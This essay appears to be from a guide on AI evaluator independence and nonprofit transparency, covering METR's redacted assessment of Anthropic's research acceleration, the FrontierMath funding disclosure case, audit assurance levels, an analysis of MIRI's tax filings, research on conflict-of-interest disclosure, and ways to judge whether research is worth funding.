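Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest cannot learn much about an AI company from the outside. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR read the private version and used it to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which nobody could have calculated from the public report.

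A company that grants access sets conditions and can usually end the arrangement. The evaluator has little bargaining power, because there are only a few frontier AI companies and any of them can invite someone else. But the evaluator can offer credibility, which a company cannot produce by assessing itself, and it should use that to negotiate terms before the work starts. If it waits until it has spent weeks reading confidential records, rejecting the company's terms means abandoning findings it cannot publish anywhere else.

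### What to negotiate

The agreement should settle at least six matters, including the company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication (the "redaction right").

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The company chooses the questions and can drop one partway through. | The evaluator chooses the questions and can report any request the company refuses. |
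| Who may publish | The company edits the findings and puts them in its own document. | The evaluator publishes its own report, and the company can only point out errors. |
| Redaction rights | The company can remove anything that is not already public. | The company can remove only listed kinds of information and must give a reason each time. |
| Right to say that redaction happened | The evaluator cannot mention redactions, or even the agreement. | The evaluator can say what kind of evidence is missing and how far its conclusions depend on it. |
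| Duration | Access lasts a few days, and secrecy lasts forever. | Access lasts long enough to follow up surprises, and secrecy has an end date. |
| Protection from retaliation | The company can end access at any time without explanation. | The company must give notice and written reasons, which the evaluator can publish, and agrees not to sue over honest findings. |

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had some of the weaker terms. METR could use the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. METR could have withheld its approval, which gave it some protection, but readers cannot tell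 from the final text what Anthropic changed.

METR dealt with this better when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences. In the original review, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

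Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished internal evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether withholding it was appropriate. If the evaluator doesn't consider this, only the company decides whether the evidence should be withheld. METR (2026) had covered the redactions in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, after reading the unredacted version.

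The right to say that redaction happened affects how readers should interpret every report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR looked at AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it pointed out. That statement is reassuring only because METR was free to say the opposite, as it did that November.

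### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

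METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

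Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some items hard to describe without revealing them.

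METR could also publish things that Anthropic may not have welcomed. It reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

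Readers can check part of the reasoning behind the main finding because METR published its analysis of a benchmark index. In that analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also reported that other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can therefore see that the benchmark evidence alone is compatible with a fairly modest acceleration.

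Readers cannot run the unreleased models to confirm their scores, and they cannot see the evidence that led METR to settle on a figure near two. They also have to take METR's word for its rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They are not told how Anthropic divides its computing power, only that METR did not finish checking this.

The redactions did more harm because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Even METR's own team was not unanimous, according to Brinsa. Readers could rely on an honest witness to say whether a single clear number was high or low, but when evidence takes judgement to interpret, they need to know whether they would have judged it the same way.

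In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, interprets METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That may be the report's most worrying claim, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise, which nobody outside the negotiations can confirm.

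### FrontierMath

METR's readers at least knew that Anthropic had a say in the text. In the FrontierMath case, the people doing the work did not know that OpenAI was involved, because its involvement was kept from them under an agreement with the company.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The problems had to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. Epoch had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email.

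On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor using the name "Meemi" complained on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular in AI safety, that Epoch had not actively told contributors about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know OpenAI would have this access. They had been careful not to leak problems by email, and most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had known about OpenAI's access.

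Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said that its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not consistently, and it had not named the company.

The secrecy clause did the most damage because it prevented Epoch from being honest with its own contributors. The access terms made matters worse. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and when it announced its score, Epoch was still preparing a "holdout set" of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, so nobody else could read exactly what it had promised.

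No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This result does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Still, the case shows why a benchmark's owner should not be the only one to report scores on it.

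Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would see the problems and what they might use them for. It also published a fuller account of OpenAI's rights and set aside about 50 problems as the holdout set. These changes deal with most of what went wrong, but OpenAI still owns much of a test that people use to compare it with its rivals. People making that comparison should give more weight to scores on the holdout problems.

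An evaluator should refuse any contract that stops it from naming the company funding its work. Epoch might have lost OpenAI's funding by insisting on disclosure, but it was asking mathematicians to contribute on trust, and they were entitled to know whom they were helping.

### The evaluators' letter and Anthropic's terms

In its September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed standard terms covering access, publication rights and protection from retaliation, as well as independence. Anthropic set out its own approach on 15 October, when it announced METR's employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 adds in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that their access was close to that of Anthropic's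 risk team and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

The table compares the letter with what Anthropic announced and with how the autumn assessment went.

| Subject | The letter | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff. | METR's access is close to that of Anthropic's risk team, but Anthropic could decline individual requests in the autumn assessment. |
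| Publication | Evaluators publish findings and evidence, and describe their access and terms. | METR publishes its results. |
| Redaction | Companies can redact for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the autumn assessment. |
| Number of evaluators | Companies use several organizations and let them report disagreements. | Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. |
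| Retaliation | Companies protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding over unflattering findings. | METR warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. |

Anthropic comes closest to providing the access the letter asks for. It let METR use the risk team's tools, which is much more access than ten days with a model and a questionnaire. Anthropic also uses several evaluators, as the letter asks. However, one of them, Accenture, formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and would struggle to meet the letter's ban on other significant commercial ties.

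The biggest difference is over redaction. Anthropic had no veto, so it could not stop METR from publishing its conclusion, but it could redact most of the support for it. The letter's terms might have allowed much of this redaction, since they permit redactions that protect critical intellectual property. But Anthropic would have had to justify each redaction on one of the listed grounds, and the redactions would eventually have expired.

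An expiry date would do Anthropic fairly little harm. AI companies replace their models every few months, so most technical details from October 2026 should be of limited use to rivals two years later. Other researchers could still use them to check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and METR would know to expect this. A company with a good reason to keep something secret for longer could ask for an extension and say publicly that it had done so.

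Retaliation is harder to prevent by contract. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement and say its needs have changed. Requiring notice and reasons makes this more embarrassing but does not stop it. Using several evaluators helps somewhat, because the others can report that one has left. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If others can repeat a test, a company also gains less by removing the evaluator who ran it first.

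### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a way to address this, because they can see information the public cannot and report reasoned conclusions.

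Anthropic's reason for the redactions in the autumn assessment was that the removed details could help other AI developers move faster. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast should take this seriously, since a report about dangerous acceleration would defeat its purpose if it showed rivals how to accelerate. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind any particular redaction. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

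Evaluators can also leak or lose what AI companies give them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it called both near misses and spent more on security. A ten-person evaluator that wants access like METR's has to budget for security as well.

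METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models codenames and lets only the researchers working on a model see its output. It also has a policy that staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping judgements about them except in official communications. These are sensible ways to avoid leaks, but they mean that some of the people who know most about the companies can say little about them in public debate, so it matters more that the official reports are frank.

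In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She says outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, brings in scientists who gain less from moving fast, and exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which had an appendix on its methods, though METR did not share its prompts or code.

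The first benefit she names is that competitors would learn how a company monitors its models. This is close to what Anthropic fears, which is that they would learn how it improves them. On many safety topics, a company can publish the first without revealing the second. That is much harder in a study of how fast a company's research is moving, because most of the evidence about risk is also evidence about how to make progress.

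As a possible compromise, a company could disclose unredacted material confidentially to someone with public authority. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that redaction made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

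Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence. He is right in principle, because White's reasons concern what competitors might learn. Anthropic could fairly ask how the committee would keep the report secret, and might offer to let a few members and a technical adviser read it under supervision. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report too, by subpoena.

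### Grading what an audit can assure

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to make secrecy less of an obstacle by telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
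- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** go further, but auditors do not yet have the technology or organization to carry them out. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

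Grades would help readers compare evaluations that look alike. METR's ten-day evaluation of Mythos 5.1 and its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic were both independent, but the longer one deserves much more confidence. By the paper's descriptions, it probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because METR saw a great deal of private data but studied only one question and relied on Anthropic's own records.

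To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access on terms that companies can accept. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would need a way to check the summary, especially if the company's own model wrote it. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would see a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version.

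Assurance levels measure how sure the auditor can be, so the public could still be unable to check an AAL-4 audit if most of its evidence is redacted. The paper proposes supervising auditors by requiring accreditation, which a supervisory body could withdraw. Some of its authors work at METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which would be candidates to carry out these audits, so it is to their credit that they want auditors to be supervised.

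Accreditation works best when auditors have an agreed standard to apply, such as a requirement that a company keep its stated safeguards switched on. Cotra doubts that such standards exist yet for the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies' claims are too vague to verify and the science is too young. Until such standards exist, evaluators should press hardest for the right to publish evidence on the questions that need the most judgement, and can accept more secrecy where a yes or no would be enough.

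Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's estimate for Anthropic describes October 2026, and a new model or a change in how Anthropic uses AI could soon make it wrong. An agreement that gives an evaluator access for one report should therefore let the evaluator return, or at least announce that its findings are out of date.

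## Deciding what to publish, in proportion to size

An evaluator that presses AI companies to publish their evidence can expect outsiders to want the same openness from it. US law already requires most charities to make their Form 990 public. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, charities must file the full form once they reach $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets. Smaller ones can file a shorter version, and those with less than $50,000 in revenue need only send an electronic postcard.

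### Reading a Form 990

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits. It studies and publicizes the risks of AI that is smarter than people. Its Form 990 for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), shows what readers can learn from these filings and how they can misread them.

MIRI had revenue of $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million. It has lived partly on savings since 2021, when it received $25.8 million in contributions, according to earlier filings on ProPublica. Its balance sheet shows net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for 28 months at the same rate of spending. Donors had restricted $6.25 million of that to particular purposes or periods, so the unrestricted part would have lasted less than 17 months. Savings on this scale protect an organization from pressure by donors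 but also let it ignore their criticism for longer.

The form names directors, officers and the best-paid staff. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, its chair and head researcher, received $599,970, plus $12,018 in other compensation. ProPublica lists his pay as $188,233 in 2022 and $573,477 in 2023. The 2023 filing also lists him as chair for the first time, in place of Edwin Evans, an unpaid director. In Schedule O, where charities explain their answers, MIRI says the board compared salaries across the industry and that people with a conflict of interest recused themselves from the discussion and the vote. That is a sound procedure, and AI companies pay leading researchers far more. But a donor would have to ask MIRI why his pay tripled and which employers the board used for comparison.

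Ready-made ratios can mislead. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a machine-generated profile, puts Yudkowsky's total pay at 39.9% of MIRI's revenue, but revenue was unusually low that year, and his pay was about 9% of spending. ProPublica labels 48.1% of MIRI's spending "executive compensation". The five paid officers received about $1.45 million, or 22% of spending, so the larger figure must include researchers and other staff who are not officers.

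Readers should also check every pay column. MIRI's chief financial officer has a zero in the main column and $117,221 under "other". Schedule F, which covers activities abroad, lists the same amount for a contractor elsewhere in North America who handles the finances, so he is evidently paid. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that Elizabeth Barnes, one of METR's leaders, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from a related organization.

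MIRI reported five voting directors, three of them independent. The other two are presumably Yudkowsky and the president, Nate Soares, whom MIRI pays. Evans would then be one of the three independent directors, because gifts do not affect independence on the form. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him as a donor of at least $500,000, so readers can take his gift into account.

According to Schedule O, the chief executive's team and other managers review the draft return, but the schedule doesn't mention the board. The board's role is worth asking about, because charities whose boards received the form before filing were less likely to report a theft or other diversion of assets. MIRI attached no Schedule L, which normally means a charity had no deals with insiders above the reporting thresholds. Smaller deals and deals with friends can still go unreported.

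Form 990s give the least detail about the work itself. In its 2022 filing, as Siviq reproduces it, MIRI said its core team "continued to make progress on our main research agendas" while its leaders looked for new directions. Donors could not tell from this whether the old agendas had failed. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, has five areas of work, but its *Form 990 (2024)* (2026) lists all $6.39 million of programme spending under one heading. Lobbying is easier to follow. MIRI spent $56,933 on it, about 12% of what the law allowed.

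An audit provides more recent and more reliable figures. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, dated July 2026, shows that outreach spending rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million while research spending fell from $3.25 million to $1.76 million. A donor who gave money for research would want to know about that shift. But auditors check whether the accounts are fair, not whether the work was useful, and MIRI's auditors expressly gave no opinion on how well its internal controls worked.

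### Finding the donors

Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, usually those who give $5,000 or more, although many publicly supported charities can use a higher threshold. Most charities can remove the names and addresses from the public copy. Groups organized under section 501(c)(4), including many that lobby, have not had to give the IRS donors' names since 2020. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the state their full Schedule B, in a case brought by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

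Readers can find some donors by searching the tax returns of private foundations, which must list their grants. This doesn't work for money given through a donor-advised fund, a charity account whose holder recommends grants, because the charity's return names the recipient but not the account holder.

Schedule A, which tests whether a charity has broad public support, shows how much the charity depends on large donors without naming them. MIRI reported $16.3 million in contributions over five years, including about $4.4 million from the part of large donors' gifts that exceeded 2% of total support. By this measure, MIRI looks only moderately dependent on its largest donors. But charities can leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation, and MIRI's figure for 2021 is about $20.5 million lower than the contributions ProPublica shows for that year, a gap larger than MIRI's reported five-year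 total.

MIRI voluntarily fills some of this gap by listing donors who have given at least $500,000. They include Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation and three anonymous cryptocurrency investors. The list omits how much each gave, so readers still cannot tell how much MIRI depends on any one of them.

### UK accounts and sponsored projects

In England and Wales, all but the smallest registered charities file accounts and a trustees' annual report with the Charity Commission, which publishes them online. Trustees must explain what the charity achieved, how it benefits the public, how it recruits trustees, and how much it keeps in reserve and why. The accounts also disclose transactions with trustees and people connected to them. They usually report salaries as the number of staff in each £10,000 band above £60,000, without naming anyone. Readers therefore learn more about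 a board's reasons than they would from an American filing, but less about what each leader earns.

When a project is part of another charity, most of this information is unavailable. ProPublica lists only one filing for METR, for 2024. METR's net assets at the end of that year equalled its surplus, so it had started the year with no net assets. By then, its team had already tested GPT-4 as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose return covered the whole organization.

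The same happens under a fiscal sponsor. The answers about governance describe the sponsor's board, and the project leader's pay appears only if the leader is among the sponsor's officers or best-paid staff. A sponsored project should therefore publish its own page listing its income, spending, main funders, the sponsor's fee, the leader's pay, and who can dismiss the leader.

### What readers need beyond the law

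A nonprofit can meet all its filing duties and still leave out most of what a reader needs to judge its research. It should publish six further things:

- **Funders.** The list should give names and amounts, and say which donors' wealth comes from AI companies. METR names many of its supporters but gives no amounts beside them.
- **A conflict of interest policy.** US charities have to say whether they have one, but need not post the text. METR does.
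- **The board's ties.** Biographies usually list achievements. Readers also need to know which directors have worked with the founder, for a funder or at an AI company.
- **Null results.** If a nonprofit runs ten studies and publishes the three that found something alarming, its readers will overestimate the danger. A dated list of projects, including abandoned ones, lets them see what is missing.
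- **Corrections.** Changes should be visible on the page itself. METR's page has a footnote saying that it once listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI could not yet do.
- **Leaders' departures.** METR's 2024 filing gives one person the title "CEO/COO" and another "CTO/CEO", which suggests that the top job changed hands. The form does not require a reason. One sentence saying whether a leader resigned or was dismissed, and who decided, would usually be enough, and can leave out health and family matters.

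Each report needs a conflict of interest statement in addition to any AEF-1 checklist. AI researchers have little tradition of writing them. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only three papers had an explicit conflict of interest statement, although roughly 15–20% of the papers by purely academic teams mentioned a company in their acknowledgements.

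*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has a much fuller conflict-of-interest statement. Three of the paper's twelve authors work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The statement identifies which recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services and discloses that two of the three own shares in the company. Peer reviewers received the full statement and had to consider whether the study's design favoured the authors with conflicts. However, the statement does not discuss an author employed by Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products.

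### Whether disclosure works

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The research on the effects of disclosure seems contradictory at first.

The encouraging evidence comes from Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, the three researchers who studied thefts from charities. In *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (2015), they used charities' answers to the governance questions that the IRS added to the Form 990 in 2008, and found that charities reporting better governance, such as written policies and independent audits, tended to receive more donations. Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, found that better-governed nonprofits also produced better financial reports. Both results are correlations. Capable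 managers may write good policies and also be good at raising money, even if few donors ever open a Form 990. Neither paper tested whether a charity's work improved.

The discouraging evidence comes from experiments. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to a suggestion, and the listener takes off only $2, the listener ends up further from the truth than if the adviser had not disclosed the incentive.

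*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that warning people gives them moral permission to be biased. The paper also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment but gave advisers reputations to protect, as real advisers have, which might keep them honest. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That is little help in AI evaluation, where there are few evaluators and the company being tested often chooses which one to use.

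Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in fields such as medicine, where bias is often unintentional. The same is probably true in AI evaluation, where most evaluators sincerely believe what they write.

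The findings on donations and on advice are compatible because donors and readers use information differently. A donor choosing between charities can prefer the one with an audit and an independent board, but a reader of a conflicted report has to guess how much the conflict influenced its conclusion, and people are bad at that. An AI safety nonprofit should therefore publish its governance and funding in a form that donors can compare, but should not assume that disclosing a conflict is enough. It should take the conflicted person off the work where possible, and otherwise point readers to an assessment by someone without the conflict.

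None of this is a good argument for secrecy. The coin-jar experiments had no journalists, rival researchers or board members who could use a disclosure to challenge the adviser. Joe Bak-Coleman could criticize the job talks between a METR evaluator and Anthropic because METR had disclosed them.

### What charity ratings miss

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance checks charities against 20 standards for governance, finances, fundraising and measuring results. MIRI would easily pass the financial tests on its 2024 figures. It spent 77% of its budget on programmes, against a minimum of 65%, and its unrestricted reserves were 1.4 times its annual spending, against a maximum of three. Its board would do worse, because the standards allow only one paid director on a board of five and no paid chair, and MIRI had two paid directors, including the chair. A donor looking only at MIRI's finances would miss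 this useful warning.

Candid, which runs a large database of nonprofits, awards seals from bronze to platinum as organizations add information to their profiles. The seals reward openness, so an organization can earn one by fully describing a bad programme. Charity Navigator gives up to four stars, using tax filings and, where available, information on results, leadership and culture. Its assessments of results work best for services with countable outcomes, such as meals or vaccinations.

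None of the three schemes checks whether a research group publishes its null results, depends on one donor's fortune or has staff negotiating for jobs at a company they are testing. The share of spending that goes to programmes is a popular measure, but it is a poor guide to the quality of research and less exact than it looks. MIRI's auditors, for example, note that management divides salaries between programmes and overheads using estimates of staff time. A good rating is some evidence of competent administration, but the lack of one is weak evidence against a young research group, which may never have applied.

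### A standard for 3, 30 and 150 people

In the standard below, each size of organization also does what the smaller ones do, unless the table sets a different threshold.

| | 3 people | 30 people | 150 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | One page of income, spending, reserves and leaders' pay | Audited accounts within nine months of year-end | Spending and results for each programme |
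| Funders | Names and amounts above 5% of income, and the total from AI companies and their staff | Names and amounts above 1% of income | Names and amounts above $100,000 |
| Board and conflicts | Directors' ties and a short conflicts policy | A yearly summary of conflicts and recusals | A public register of directors' and senior staff's interests |
| Research | All projects, including abandoned ones, and dated corrections | A short write-up of each null result | Outside review of a sample of projects each year |
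| Leaders' departures | Date and a one-sentence reason | A statement approved by the board | The same for heads of major programmes |

A three-person group could put all of this on one web page. An evaluator of any size should include in every report a conflict-of-interest statement, the value of any free model access it received, and a note of any redactions.

The cost estimates start from MIRI's records. In 2022, when it had 32 employees, MIRI spent $63,478 on accounting and $13,184 on legal fees, according to Siviq, together 1.4% of its spending. The budgets below are based on its 2024 spending of about $230,000 per employee. The other figures are rough estimates, based on $200,000 a year for a full-time post, and would vary a good deal from place to place.

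| Yearly cost | 3 people | 30 people | 150 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total budget | $700,000 | $7 million | $35 million |
| Accountant | $8,000 for a review | $65,000 including an audit | $130,000 including an audit |
| Legal advice | $4,000 | $25,000 | $120,000 |
| Staff time | $8,000 (two weeks) | $50,000 (a quarter of a post) | $300,000 (one and a half posts) |
| **Total** | **$20,000 (2.9%)** | **$140,000 (2.0%)** | **$550,000 (1.6%)** |

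The smallest group spends the largest share of its budget on disclosure, even though it publishes the least. A full audit could easily double that cost, so a review, in which an accountant makes fewer checks, is the better choice unless a funder or the law requires an audit. California, for example, requires one once a charity's revenue, excluding government grants, reaches $2 million.

### Cost, privacy and box-ticking

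Disclosure takes time from research, and two weeks a year is a real burden for three people, particularly if each funder wants a different report. Funders could add about 3% to small grants to cover the cost and accept the public page in place of their own forms. Much of the information also takes little work to publish, because a well-run group already knows who funds it and which projects it has abandoned.

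Donors have good reasons to want privacy. Some fear harassment or repeated requests for money, and an employee of an AI company might not want colleagues to know about a gift to one of its critics. A nonprofit can protect them by publishing the amount and the source of the wealth without the name, much as MIRI does when it calls a donor an "Ethereum cryptocurrency investor". The board should know who the donor is and state whether the donor has ties to an AI company. But if one anonymous donor supplies more than about 10% of income, readers cannot judge the nonprofit's independence, and the nonprofit should either persuade the donor to be named or decline part of the gift. An evaluator should use a lower limit.

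Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If donors reward charities for having a conflict of interest policy, some charities will download one and never use it. Names, amounts and dates are harder to fake than a "yes" on a form. Readers learn more about how a policy works from a statement that two people recused themselves from three decisions last year because of conflicts than from the policy itself. Once a year, a director who isn't part of management could pick a few published claims and ask staff for the records behind them.

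## Judging whether the research is worth funding

From a nonprofit's filings and disclosures, a donor can learn who governs it, who pays for it and which projects it has dropped. The donor still has to work out whether the research is any good. Suppose a ten-person group asks for $1 million to find out whether monitoring software can catch AI agents that hide what they are doing. An assessor could take these steps:

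1. Write down what the group wants to change, who would have to act differently and by when. "Making AI safer" is too vague to test, but "getting one frontier AI company to adopt a better monitor by the end of 2028" is not.
2. Collect what the group has produced, including software, private reports and abandoned projects, and find out who has used it. The group's own list of highlights is only a start.
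3. Pay outsiders to judge a sample of the work. At least one should understand the subject but doubt the group's approach, and none should be hoping for a job there.
4. Estimate what would have happened without the money. The difference is the grant's counterfactual impact.
5. Compare the cost with other ways of getting the same result, such as paying a university team.
6. Record a forecast, with a probability and a date, and check it when the date comes.

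A $1 million request justifies all of this work. For a $50,000 request, an assessor might spend an afternoon reviewing the group's aims and outputs, call one person outside the group and write down a forecast.

### Why the easy measures mislead

Donors often start with the overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes on administration, but a group with a higher ratio could easily be a better use of their money. For example, one group might spend 10% on administration and 90% on research nobody uses, while another spends 30% on administration, including a lawyer who negotiates access to AI companies' models.

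Funders who count papers give METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic the same weight as a four-page workshop paper. They also reward groups for splitting one result into three papers and for avoiding questions that might not produce anything publishable.

Citations at least show that other researchers noticed the work, but they take years to build up and depend on how many people work on the subject. A paper on getting models to follow instructions can receive thousands of citations from engineers who want a more useful product, while a report that leads a regulator to change a rule may receive none. In a field this small, many citations also come from friends and former colleagues.

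These numbers can still point to a problem. A group that has spent $5 million over three years and released nothing should have to explain why.

### How reliable expert judgement is

If counting doesn't work, a funder has to ask people who understand the research. Much of the evidence on how well such people judge research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

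Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process and compared how 43 reviewers rated the same 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two who found the same flaws could give different scores.

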